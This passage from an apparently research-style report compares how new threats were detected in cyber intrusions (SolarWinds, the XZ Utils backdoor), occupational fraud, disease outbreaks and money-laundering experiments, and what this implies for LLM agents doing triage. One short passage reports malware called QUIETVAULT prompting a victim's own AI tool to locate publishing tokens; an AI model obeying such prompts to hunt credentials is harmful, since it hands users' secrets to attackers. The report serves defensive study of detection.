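In the autumn of 2020, software at FireEye, a US computer-security company, alerted staff that an employee had registered a second device for access to the company's network. As Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain* recounts, the security team asked the employee and learned that he had not registered one. Someone else had got past FireEye's two-factor authentication, which requires a code from a registered device as well as a password, and had stolen tools the company used for simulated attacks. The investigation led to SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks. Intruders had hidden malicious code in Orion updates, which customers then installed.

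Among the famous cases, this one comes closest to a counterexample, because an automated system noticed something first. Without the notification, nobody would have had a reason to question the employee. But the notification only reported a new device, and employees often register new devices, especially when a popular phone comes out. A busy analyst could easily have closed the alert. The employee's answer settled the matter, and it wasn't in any log. An LLM agent could ask the same question if its developers let it contact staff, but one that could only search logs would have found a genuine employee with what looked like a new phone.

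Existing typologies covered some parts of the attack better than others. According to FireEye, a malicious program called TEARDROP shared no code with any earlier malware, so signatures made from older programs were unlikely to catch it. The intruders' behaviour was more familiar, and CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, matches it to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. The forged login tokens, for example, come under "Use Alternate Authentication Material".

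CISA's matching supports the argument that new threats mostly consist of known steps. But CISA did it after the discovery, when everybody knew which accounts to look at. The forged tokens let the intruders act as real users with full authentication, so a defender could have detected them only by noticing that those users were behaving strangely.

Other experts had dealt with the same intruders months earlier. Volexity (2020), a firm that investigates breaches, reported that the group entered a US think tank through its SolarWinds Orion software in June and July 2020, after breaking in twice by other routes. Volexity's investigators suspected the SolarWinds server at the time. But according to a statement in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020), they did not fully understand how the breach had occurred and therefore did not report it to SolarWinds.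 The wider campaign stayed hidden for about five more months.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression package that many versions of Linux include. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor, hidden code that would probably have let an attacker into computers through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor while looking into a performance problem on a development version of the Debian operating system.

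Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described two odd symptoms. Logins took a lot of processing power, and valgrind, a program that checks other software, reported memory errors. A login attempt that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the package. He then recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. The backdoor spent the extra time searching tables of function names in memory so that it could take over the step that checks a user's key.

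Attacks on widely used software components were a known category by 2024, partly because of SolarWinds, but Freund was not checking for one and said he was not a security researcher. A reviewer who was checking would have had trouble finding the backdoor, because the attacker had disguised most of the code as test files and included another piece only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

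Freund and Markopolos both knew from experience how the thing they were examining should behave, and both had a practical reason, unrelated to security or crime, to find out why it didn't. Neither was working through a queue of alerts. A bank reviewer with ten minutes per case can rarely work this way, and neither can an agent that must either match each case to a known pattern or close it.

Here too, software had produced a true warning when valgrind reported memory errors caused by the backdoor. Whoever controlled the developer's account discussed supposed fixes on public mailing lists and released a new version that worked around the errors. Anyone who saw the warning could therefore find a harmless explanation for it, and Freund is the person known to have looked further.

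### Newer threats and missing logs

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual review from a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches, describes a more recent threat, a credential-stealing program called QUIETVAULT. In one intrusion, it gave prompts to an AI tool on the victim's own computer, which helped it find the access tokens that developers use for publishing code. Using the victim's AI tool this way is recent, but credential theft is an old crime, so in the terms of the student's case, QUIETVAULT is closer to a variant than to a scheme without precedent. Mandiant's summary describes what the program did but not how it was first noticed.

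Some intrusions stay hidden for so long that nobody can reconstruct how they began. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment that cannot run the usual detection software. In the cases Mandiant handled, it went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time somebody finds the backdoor, the first ten months of evidence are typically gone.

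### What famous catches leave out

Case histories have a more basic limitation, which is that they only cover threats someone found. If human investigators missed 95 percent of new laundering schemes, the published accounts would all describe the other 5 percent, and readers would overestimate how well investigators detect new schemes.

The famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample of the threats that people found. People are more likely to write about an engineer who uncovers a backdoor because of a half-second delay than about a detection rule that works as intended. Automated systems may have caught many new attacks that nobody wrote up, or blocked them without anyone realising they were new. This bias favours human investigators, and nobody knows how large it is.

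Most accounts also omit the people who saw the same signs and did nothing. Suppose 2,000 engineers encounter a login slowed by a backdoor, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of tracing the cause. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The public would probably hear of a brilliant discovery in both cases, even though each engineer in the second is a hundred times more likely to make it. Many people can examine the same open-source component, but a bank usually gives a case to one reviewer, so its chance of catching a new scheme is much closer to a single person's.

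The Madoff case is unusual because someone counted the failures to detect the fraud. Kotz's team interviewed 122 people and searched about 3.7 million e-mails to reconstruct what the SEC had done. Professional investors also missed the fraud or ignored what they saw. In *Requested Files*, Markopolos described a European fund that asked to send in outside accountants, heard that only Madoff's brother could audit the business, and invested a few hundred million dollars anyway. Most people with the opportunity to see through the fraud did not, but Markopolos and the hedge fund manager did, and a few employees of another investment firm set out similar doubts in internal e-mails. Two sceptical articles also appeared in 2001.

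The Madoff, SolarWinds and XZ cases show that people can notice a threat without a matching typology, and that investigators with a strong lead can fail. Finding out how often either happens would require counting cases. These cases also can't show whether human investigators do better than LLM agents, because no LLM agent took part in the investigations.

### How most frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated first came to light. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases between January 2024 and September 2025 in which people stole from or cheated the organisations they worked for. The table gives the main methods of detection.

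| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |

Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition since 1996. In the latest edition, employees supplied 55 percent of tips, and customers and vendors supplied about a third. These people often know things that no transaction record contains, such as that a supplier does not exist or that a colleague has suddenly become rich.

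Automated monitoring detected fewer frauds than people discovered by accident, and a lack of software does not explain the difference. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82 percent of organisations used some form of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half used anomaly detection or automated rules.

There are several reasons not to read the 3 percent as the recall of automated systems. The figure classifies each case by what first raised suspicion, so a fraud found by an auditor who followed up an odd result from the software may well appear under "internal audit". A payment that software blocks at once may never become a case for an examiner. Theft by insiders is also a different problem from stolen cards or money mules, where the bank sees every transaction and the culprit has no colleagues at the bank. Automated monitoring took a median of seven months to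 find the frauds it caught, compared with twelve for tips. This may be because the software is quicker, or because it catches only the frauds that leave a clear trace early.

More importantly, the survey counts all frauds, and most are familiar. Ninety percent of the cases involved the theft or misuse of an employer's assets, for example through false invoices or padded expenses. ACFE does not separate out schemes that were new to the organisation's list, so its figures cannot show whether tips matter more or less for those. Tips may matter more because a rule needs somebody to have described the scheme already, but people may also find it harder to notice that something is wrong when a scheme is unfamiliar.

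In 52 percent of the computer intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43 percent the year before. An outsider told the victim in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14 percent. Such an announcement usually indicates ransomware, since those attackers need the victim to know. "Internal" detection includes both software and people, so the 52 percent figure doesn't show which detected the intrusion first. FireEye's discovery would count as internal in either case.

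Despite this improvement, the median time that intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean operatives who get hired as remote IT workers. The median for both kinds of intrusion was 122 days. A hired operative logs in with a real account and does a real job, so there may be no malware to match and little unusual behaviour to detect.

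Both sets of figures have the selective-labels problem because they cover only investigated cases. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that asked it to investigate, and ACFE's come from cases its members chose to submit. Neither set shows what share of all threats anyone found, and ACFE acknowledges that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

### LLM agents in live fraud work

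Banks and their suppliers could in principle provide better evidence from the agents they already use, but the public evidence so far is mostly about other things. FNBO, for example, reported that it researches alerts faster, which does not show what schemes its agents miss when they close alerts by mistake.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026), a literature survey, coded 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work, of which 18 concerned fraud and investigation. The 49 sources include benchmarks, designs and other surveys, so not all of them describe live systems.

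None of the 18 studies reported calibration, which measures how well a model's probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the cases it rates 80 percent likely to be fraud are fraud. Without knowing this, a bank can't rely on the model's scores to decide which cases to escalate. None of the studies reported how much time or money each decision takes. Only one focused on drift, the change in patterns over time, although new schemes are one of its main causes. Most reported performance on fixed collections of past data, or accuracy in case studies.

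The evidence on agents that investigate over several steps comes mainly from three systems. These include Co-Investigator AI, a design for drafting suspicious activity reports, and the FAA Framework, which investigates credit-card fraud in about seven steps per case. The FAA Framework's developers evaluated 500 investigations, a large number for this literature, and measured whether the agent found relevant evidence, whether its reasoning was consistent and how much text it processed. An agent could do well on all three measures and still close every case of a scheme that was new to it.

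Gabani fixed the collection in May 2026 and did the coding alone, so nobody has checked how far a second reader would agree. The collection has little on bank fraud, partly because publishing details of a working system can help the criminals it is meant to catch. Some banks may therefore know much more about their agents' failures than they have published. Live measurement is still possible in the neighbouring field of content moderation. One study in the survey tested its system on a working livestreaming platform against a comparison group, and views of unwanted streams fell by 6 to 8 percent.

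## Evidence from disease surveillance

Public health has better records than banking of how people and systems detected new threats and what they missed. An outbreak leaves behind patients, samples and antibodies, so researchers can often estimate afterwards how many cases a surveillance system missed. Most of this evidence predates LLM agents. It can show what happens when people or software work from a list of known diseases, but not whether an LLM agent would do better with the same list.

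### What each method has to know in advance

Notifiable-disease reporting depends more than other kinds of disease surveillance on knowing in advance what to look for. A health authority lists the diseases it wants reported, and doctors and laboratories report every case they find. CDC, the US public-health agency, publishes case definitions for the diseases on the US list and receives the reports through local and state health departments. Software can then compare the latest count for each disease with the expected number.

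Surveillance that counts reports of listed diseases can work almost perfectly for those diseases. The review *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* includes an evaluation of China's automated alerts for dengue fever. The alerts detected every outbreak, took a median of three days to do so, and had a specificity of 99.8 percent, so false alarms were rare. But a disease without a name produces no reports to count. Baker, Huang and colleagues (2016) found a similar gap in hospital surveillance. In *Lack of Comprehensive Outbreak Detection in Hospitals*, they surveyed 33 hospitals, all of which looked for clusters of only a few pathogens chosen beforehand.

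Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms instead of diagnoses. A health department might track how many people come to emergency rooms with fever each day, or how much diarrhoea medicine pharmacies sell, and investigate when the number jumps. This is a kind of anomaly detection that doesn't require anyone to know the disease, though people still have to choose which symptoms to count and where.

The idea owes a lot to an outbreak in Milwaukee in 1993, when the parasite *Cryptosporidium* got into the drinking water and made more than 400,000 people ill. Scientists already knew of the parasite, but doctors did not have to report it and the standard laboratory test for parasites did not cover it. According to *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak.

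Event-based surveillance scans news, social media and rumours for reports of unusual illness. *Global Infectious Disease Surveillance and Detection* (Institute of Medicine, 2007) covers several early networks, including ProMED, an e-mail service whose expert moderators check and comment on reports, and HealthMap, which collects reports automatically. These networks can detect a disease that has no name or test, as long as someone has noticed it and written about it.

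In untargeted genetic sequencing, a laboratory reads the mix of genetic material in a sample, such as a patient's spinal fluid or a city's sewage, without choosing a pathogen to look for. The method still requires a sample that contains the pathogen and a way to pick out the pathogen's fragments from the rest.

### AIDS, 1981

In 1981 the CDC held the US supply of pentamidine, a drug for a rare lung infection, *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. So few people needed the drug that doctors had to request it from the agency and explain why the patient needed it. The infection mainly affected people with weak immune systems, so doctors usually gave cancer, an organ transplant or an inherited disorder as the reason. Sandra Ford, the technician who handled the requests, noticed that some were for young men with no such explanation, and told a supervisor that spring.

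Meanwhile, the immunologist Michael Gottlieb and several colleagues in Los Angeles had noticed the pneumonia in young gay men they were treating. Their report on five patients, which CDC published on June 5, was the first published description of what became known as AIDS.

Each request for pentamidine was valid, because the patient had the infection and the drug was a suitable treatment. A reviewer who checked each form separately against the criteria for releasing the drug would have approved them all. Ford noticed that the usual explanation was repeatedly missing. Ford could notice this because the requests came to one office and the doctors had to give a reason. If a separate agent had handled each case, it would have had the doctor's reason but could not have noticed the repetition, unless the system's developers let the agents see one another's cases.

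This detection still came late. Genetic studies have since suggested that HIV reached the United States around 1970, so it had been spreading for about a decade. People usually carry the virus for years before they become seriously ill, so no method based on symptoms could have found it in its first months.

### West Nile virus, 1999

In August 1999 Deborah Asnis, an infectious-disease specialist at a hospital in Queens, New York, called the city health department about two patients with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) and unusual muscle weakness. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) dates the outbreak's first illness to August 9. The health department learned of the problem 14 days later and contacted the CDC 6 days after that.

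CDC tested the patients for antibodies to related viruses already known in the United States. The best match was St. Louis encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread, and in early September the city announced this diagnosis and started spraying for mosquitoes. Crows had also been dying in large numbers. Tracey McNamara, a pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, examined dead crows and then dead flamingos. She doubted the diagnosis because St. Louis encephalitis does not normally kill birds. Another candidate, eastern equine encephalitis, should have killed the zoo's emus, but they were healthy. McNamara pressed for more tests, and later that month laboratories identified the cause as West Nile virus or a very close relative.

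Scientists had known about West Nile virus since 1937, but it was new to the Americas and missing from the American test panel. The antibody test therefore gave the nearest match on its list, much as the classifier labelled a raccoon a dog. The wrong label did fairly little harm, because officials had already escalated the case and killing mosquitoes was the right response to either virus. But it made the dead birds look irrelevant to anyone who trusted it.

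This suggests that an LLM agent does much less harm by reporting a case under the wrong typology than by closing it. An agent that reports the refund scheme as ordinary card fraud still alerts someone to it. The risk is that investigators then look only for evidence of card fraud.

### Who notices outbreaks first

Doctors play a large part in both stories, and in a much larger set of cases. Ashford and colleagues reviewed the trip reports from 1,099 investigations that CDC's field epidemiologists carried out between 1988 and 1999, and recorded who first alerted health authorities to each outbreak.

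| First source of the report | Outbreaks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health departments | 335 | 30.5% |
| Healthcare providers | 270 | 24.6% |
| Infection-control staff | 129 | 11.7% |
| Existing surveillance systems | 55 | 5.0% |
| Other sources, including foreign ministries and private citizens | 129 | 11.7% |
| More than one source | 58 | 5.3% |
| Unclear or not recorded | 123 | 11.2% |

The 5 percent for surveillance systems is close to the figure in ACFE's survey, where automated monitoring detected 3 percent of occupational frauds. Ashford and colleagues suspect that doctors' share is higher than reported, because many of the outbreaks credited to health departments probably began with a call from a doctor. But the figures cover only outbreaks for which a state or foreign agency had asked for help, and routine systems may have caught many simpler ones that never needed a CDC team. The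 software of the 1990s was also much more limited than today's.

Informal reports matter even more where health systems are weak. In *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, Bruckner and Checchi (2011) found that officials detected 10 outbreaks by analysing surveillance data, health facilities formally reported another 10, and 15 more came to light through informal reports, including rumours. The median delay from onset to detection was 29 days.

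Neither set of figures separates new diseases from familiar ones, and doctors are probably less reliable for some new diseases. Van den Wijngaard points out that SARS and many other dangerous infections cause common symptoms, such as pneumonia, and that an individual doctor may see only one or two of the patients. AIDS and West Nile virus produced patients who looked strange to a specialist, but a new disease that looks like influenza may not seem strange until somebody adds up the cases from several hospitals, as syndromic surveillance does.

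### Counting symptoms in New York

New York City has published an unusually frank account of how well this kind of surveillance worked. From November 2001, the health department received a daily file of emergency-room visits. A program sorted each patient's main complaint into vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, respiratory illness or "other", and flagged any count that was abnormally high across the city or in one area. By 2004 the files covered about 90 percent of the city's emergency visits.

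*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, compares the vomiting and diarrhoea signals with 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that the city's health department investigated over the same period. The system detected none of the outbreaks, though it raised 236 signals, or about seven a month. Three-quarters of the 98 citywide signals came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, and staff could not link any of the 138 local signals to an outbreak.

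In 36 of the 49 outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency room, so a better algorithm would not have helped. In two other outbreaks, patients arrived as a group and the hospital logged them under a phrase such as "school incident", which the program could not turn into a symptom. A language model could plausibly fix this, since it could read the phrase and ask what had happened at the school.

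One outbreak shows why tuning the system was difficult. A virus made 150 children at a grade school ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency room, where a doctor reported the outbreak the same day. The hospital was not yet part of the system, so Balter and colleagues later ran its data through the usual analysis. The strongest signal, six diarrhoea cases in the school's area when 0.2 were expected, would probably not have triggered an investigation. Analysing schoolchildren separately produced clearer signals, but looking at four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 signals a year.

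Some of the 236 signals may have been real outbreaks that nobody confirmed. Staff wrote up only 20 of the investigations, most patients had left before anyone could take a sample, and their charts contained little about what they had eaten or whom they had met. So even among the signals the system had flagged, the department had only a rough idea of how many were real outbreaks. A total also gives investigators little information. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of a hospital that expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and gets 55. The system can't identify the extra five, so someone has to look into all 55.

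Results elsewhere have been better. *Syndromic Surveillance* describes a comparison in which four research teams ran their algorithms on data from five metropolitan areas without knowing when outbreaks had occurred. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best algorithm found all eight respiratory outbreaks, and the teams typically found six of the seven gastrointestinal ones. Detection also depends heavily on the type of data used. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* reports a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 4 to 14 percent for drug sales in San Francisco and 73 percent for French health-insurance records tested on simulated outbreaks.

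New York estimated its system's running cost, including routine follow-up of signals, at $150,000 a year, a modest sum for a large city. Making the system more sensitive to one kind of outbreak made it less useful for others, which was a harder problem than the cost. A program that looks for fever with a rash will be good at finding smallpox, because the combination is rare, but it won't find a disease with different symptoms. To avoid this trade-off, designers need some idea of what is coming, which they lack when a threat is new.

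### COVID-19 and a definition that was too narrow

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China told hospitals to report "pneumonia of unknown cause", a category for diseases that were not on its list. *Epidemiology of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* recounts that hospitals in Wuhan used this category on December 29, 2019 to identify the first four reported cases, all connected to a seafood market. Doctors had become worried a few days earlier. The category let them report a patient who matched nothing else, much like the box marked "Other" on the US form for suspicious activity.

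Once the new disease had its own definition, the authorities went back to matching patients to a known pattern. China's National Health Commission issued the first national definition on January 15, 2020. To count as a case, a patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets and four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, including a failed course of antibiotics. A laboratory then had to sequence the whole genome of the virus. These rules excluded anyone with only a mild cough, and anyone who caught the disease from a neighbour in another province and had no known connection to Wuhan. The official count therefore could not show that the disease was often mild or that it had spread well beyond the city.

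In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how much the later definitions changed the case count. They plotted cases by the day symptoms began and assumed that infections grew exponentially until shortly after the Wuhan lockdown on January 23, then declined. They attributed jumps in the count around each change of definition to the change itself, but allowed for patients who were already ill and now qualified.

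| Change of definition | Main difference | Increase in the share of infections detected |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2, January 18 | No need for antibiotics to have failed; a quicker PCR test could replace full sequencing | 7.1 times (4.8 to 10.9) |
| Version 2 to 4, January 27 | Links to other affected areas counted; two types of clinical sign were enough instead of three | 2.8 times (1.9 to 4.2) |
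| Version 4 to 5, early February | In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, doctors could confirm a case from symptoms and a chest scan | 4.2 times (2.6 to 7.3) |

(The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals. Version 3 changed only how doctors graded severity.)

The product of the three factors is about 83. Tsang and colleagues estimate that China would have recorded 232,000 cases by February 20, instead of 55,508, if version 5 had been in force from the start and there had been enough tests. The gap was proportionally widest at the beginning. In Wuhan, about 11,000 people who fell ill by January 1 would have met version 5's criteria, but the official count included only 114 of them, or 1 percent.

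These figures are probably the best available measurement of how much an overly narrow list can miss, but they do not isolate the list's effect, because in the same weeks laboratories became able to run many more tests and doctors became more alert. If the first definition had been as wide as the fifth, hospitals could not have tested everyone who met it. The model also treats each change as equally effective everywhere in China. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* found a similar pattern with a separate model, with 3.5 percent of cases detected before January 19 and 36.6 percent afterwards, but the causes are just as hard to separate there.

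The wider definitions also made the epidemic appear to grow faster than it did, because each one added cases that would have gone uncounted a week earlier. Before the lockdown, cases in Wuhan seemed to double every 4.5 days, but after correcting for the definitions the figure was 8.7 days. A bank that adds a new scheme to its typologies should likewise expect its confirmed cases to jump, even if the scheme is no more common than before.

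The United States repeated the mistake on a smaller scale. Until late February 2020, its testing criteria generally required recent travel to China or contact with a known case. Doctors in California had to wait to test a severely ill woman who met neither criterion. She turned out to be one of the first known cases of community spread. Branch-Elliman, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The future of automated infection detection* that emergency-room syndromic surveillance, which does not depend on a test, was also insufficient to detect the early spread. It was the middle of flu season, when a few extra patients with coughs are hard to notice.

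### What the news scanners caught

On December 30, 2019, notices from Wuhan's health authorities to local hospitals leaked online. HealthMap's software sent an alert late that evening, Boston time, with a seriousness rating of three out of five. ProMED published a fuller report about half an hour later. One of its moderators, the epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack, had been working on it for several hours, after a contact told her about discussion on Chinese social media. BlueDot, a Canadian company that combines automated scanning with human analysts, warned its clients on December 31.

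All three services were picking up what doctors in Wuhan had already noticed, although BlueDot's warning later became a popular example of AI detecting a pandemic before people did. The services got the news to the rest of the world within hours, which is valuable when officials are slow to publish. Software and people were almost equally fast, but the human moderator showed better judgement, because Pollack remembered how SARS had begun and saw why the report mattered.

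Event-based systems score well overall in published evaluations. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis, found an average detection rate of 91 percent across outbreaks, but only about 30 percent for Ebola. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. These percentages also count only outbreaks researchers knew about, so one that everyone missed would not lower them.

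### Language models that read outbreak reports

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the largest system of this kind, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). WHO launched version 2.0 on October 13, 2025, and the EIOS newsletter lists artificial intelligence, new data sources and a better multilingual interface among the changes. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use the system, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. A weakness in how EIOS filters news could therefore affect many health agencies at once.

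Much of the work with language models so far concerns extracting facts from reports. WHO's *eios collaboration* describes a tool that can use language models to collect numbers, such as suspected cases and vaccinations, from web pages, images and PDF files. *The Digital Health Perspectives*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), covers the use of language models to turn ProMED posts and WHO's outbreak bulletins into structured data. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) does this for the WHO bulletins and links the results in a searchable network. Such tools save a lot of reading, but WHO publishes a bulletin only after somebody has noticed an outbreak and officials have assessed it.

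LLM agents are also being developed for disease surveillance. *ARIES* (2026) divides outbreak monitoring among several agents that draw on data from WHO, CDC and the US National Library of Medicine. The system is meant to handle only this task and to retrieve current information, to reduce the risk of invented answers. This is sensible for questions about a known disease, such as measles in Texas, but it also ties the agents to sources in which the disease usually already has a name.

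Finding the few reports of a disease nobody has named among thousands of local news items is harder than extracting case numbers. Accuracy at extraction is not evidence that a model can do this, because a model can copy every number correctly from the articles it receives without ever receiving the important one. Testing a current model on news from December 2019 would not be fair either, because its training data already covers the COVID-19 pandemic.

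A detection system's sources matter as much as its model. EIOS added several new topic categories in the first half of 2025 to make searches more targeted, which helps with subjects people have already thought of. According to the same EIOS update, the system could no longer obtain new ProMED posts because ProMED had started charging for subscriptions. EIOS therefore lost a source in which human experts write about illnesses they cannot yet explain.

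### Sequencing without a target

Sequencing was essential to identifying the virus behind COVID-19. Laboratories read the genetic material in lung fluid from several Wuhan patients, found fragments that resembled known coronaviruses, and assembled a genome that matched none of them, which a test for a specific virus could not have done. But doctors had already picked out those patients as unusual, so sequencing revealed the cause of a threat that people had noticed without it.

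Some hospitals also use the method for difficult diagnoses, such as a brain infection that standard tests cannot explain. Although the method does not rely on a list of targets, it can still miss pathogens that leave very little genetic material in the sample.

Sequencing sewage could extend surveillance to people who never see a doctor. The main difficulty is that a new virus would make up a tiny share of the genetic fragments a laboratory reads. Suppose it accounts for one fragment in 100 million when one resident in a thousand is infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week would expect to find 10 from the virus. One that reads 10 million would expect 0.1, and would find none in about nine weeks out of ten. Reading more fragments costs more, so the budget largely determines how early the laboratory can detect the virus.

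The laboratory also has to recognise those 10 fragments as important. One approach is to look for relatives of dangerous viruses, which works for a new coronavirus but not for something with no known relatives. Another is to flag any sequence whose share keeps growing exponentially. If infections double every week, the 10 fragments become 20, then 40, then 80. This approach needs no list of pathogens, but it can also flag harmless sequences, such as those from a seasonal plant virus in people's food, and somebody has to tell them apart from dangerous ones.

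### What carries over to fraud and security

The COVID-19 figures make the closed-world argument look realistic. Competent people who knew the disease was dangerous wrote a definition that covered a small fraction of the cases, because they based it on the first patients they found. A bank that writes a typology from its first five confirmed cases could easily make the same mistake. If all five money mules were students, the bank may include "student" in the description, which would then exclude pensioners in the same scheme.

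The main difference between disease and financial crime is that criminals adapt to detection rules, for example by keeping cash deposits just under $10,000, while pathogens do not adapt to case definitions. China's requirement that cases have a link to Wuhan did not make the virus less likely to infect people with such a link. A health agency can therefore publish its definition to every doctor without reducing the share of cases it catches, but a bank that publishes its rules shows launderers what to avoid. The share of cases that a fixed list catches is therefore likely to fall faster in fraud than in disease.

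Pathogens can evade a test through natural selection, without any intent. In 2006, laboratory staff in the Swedish county of Halland investigated an unexpected drop of about a quarter in chlamydia diagnoses. They found a strain lacking the piece of DNA that two widely used tests detected. Patients with this strain tested negative and went untreated, so it spread. A fall in alerts, at a bank or a clinic, can mean that the system is missing cases.

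Some outbreaks are deliberate attacks. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health authorities recognised the outbreak within six days because salmonella was familiar, but they did not at first consider it deliberate. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) describes how an alert physician in Florida, Larry Bush, recognised the first case in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Both attacks used known pathogens, so doctors and health authorities could use existing knowledge to identify the disease even though the attacks themselves were unusual.

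Public health also has better ways to find out what it missed than money laundering investigators do, since they have no equivalent of an antibody test for people who handled the money. Antibodies remain in the blood after an infection, so researchers can test a sample of the population months later and estimate how many cases the official count left out.

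## Experiments that hide one type of threat from a detector

In a held-out type test, researchers remove one type of threat from all the data they use to fit a detector, then test the detector on that type, which stands in for a new threat. Because they know which cases belong to the removed type, they can calculate recall. A bank cannot do this for its own closed cases, because no test reveals which of them involved money laundering.

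Most of the systems in these experiments score one record at a time and are much simpler than an LLM agent that investigates a case. Systems like these still affect what an agent can catch, because they often select the cases it receives.

### Simulated money laundering

*Project Hertha* (2025) describes a test on bank payments that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub ran with the Bank of England. No real payment dataset labels all the laundering in it, so the researchers built an artificial one. AI models trained on anonymised bank data generated a year of payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. The researchers then added 2,000 laundering schemes that followed ten typologies, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1 percent of the accounts were illicit.

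The researchers trained the supervised models on labelled examples of seven typologies from the first nine months of the year and withheld the labels for the other three typologies. Each model flagged the 1 percent of accounts it rated riskiest. Flagging the same number at random would have found about 1 percent of the illicit accounts. The table gives the share of illicit accounts that each approach found, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's full report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*.

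| Approach | Known typologies | New typologies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, each bank's own records | 52% | 33% |
| Supervised model, payment system's records | 48% | 31% |
| Supervised model, bank's records plus the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% |
| Anomaly detector, payment system's records | 8% | 5% |

Here, anomaly detection found only 5 percent of the accounts in the new typologies, although people often propose it for threats that are on no list. It flagged any rare pattern, so between 92 and 95 percent of the accounts it flagged were harmless. With the same data, a supervised model trained on seven other typologies found six times as many of the accounts in the new ones. This is good evidence for the transfer argument, that knowledge of old threats helps with new ones.

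The experiment can't establish that the fall from 52 to 33 percent was caused by the lack of examples, because BIS Innovation Hub does not report results for a model trained on all ten typologies. The three withheld typologies may simply be harder to detect, and the anomaly detector's results suggest that they are. It used no labels, so withholding them could not have affected it, yet its recall was also lower on the withheld typologies, by about the same proportion. The comparison is rough with figures this low, but difficulty could explain much of the fall.

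The three withheld typologies also had a lot in common with the others, and none came close to being a scheme without precedent. Each typology in this data set combines a network shape, which is the route the money takes between accounts, with a few warning signs. One withheld typology used a "stack", in which money passes through successive layers of accounts. A typology in the training data used the same shape. The withheld typology's warning signs were a new account whose behaviour changes abruptly, dealings with risky countries, and money that moves on quickly, all of which appeared in the training data with other shapes. This typology is therefore partly a variant and partly a recombination, like the refund scheme in the student's case. The other two had unfamiliar shapes (a simple cycle and a random pattern), but most of their warning signs were familiar.

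When the banks' models also used risk scores from the operator of the payment system, they found 8 more of every 100 illicit accounts in the new typologies and 5 more in the known ones. Each bank knows a lot about its own customers but sees only its own part of a scheme. The operator sees money move between all the banks, though it knows little about the people involved.

The choice of model mattered in a similar way. The BIS Innovation Hub compared its standard supervised model with a newer neural network by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks illicit accounts above harmless ones. On the payment system's records, the neural network raised the score for known typologies only from 0.43 to 0.47, but more than doubled it for new ones, from 0.10 to 0.23. A bank that compared the models only on known typologies would have seen little reason to switch.

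### How much a trained detector loses

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) makes the comparison that Project Hertha lacks. It studies a form of triage in which a fast model reads every request that reaches a website, closes most of them, and escalates the rest to something slower, such as an LLM agent or a person.

Kisielewicz and colleagues used real requests recorded during visits to 692 websites as harmless traffic. They made attacks by inserting strings from public attack collections into some of these requests, so that attacks and harmless requests had the same kinds of addresses and field names. The attacks belonged to seven families, and they left each family in turn out of the training data and the data used to set thresholds. Each model was allowed a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

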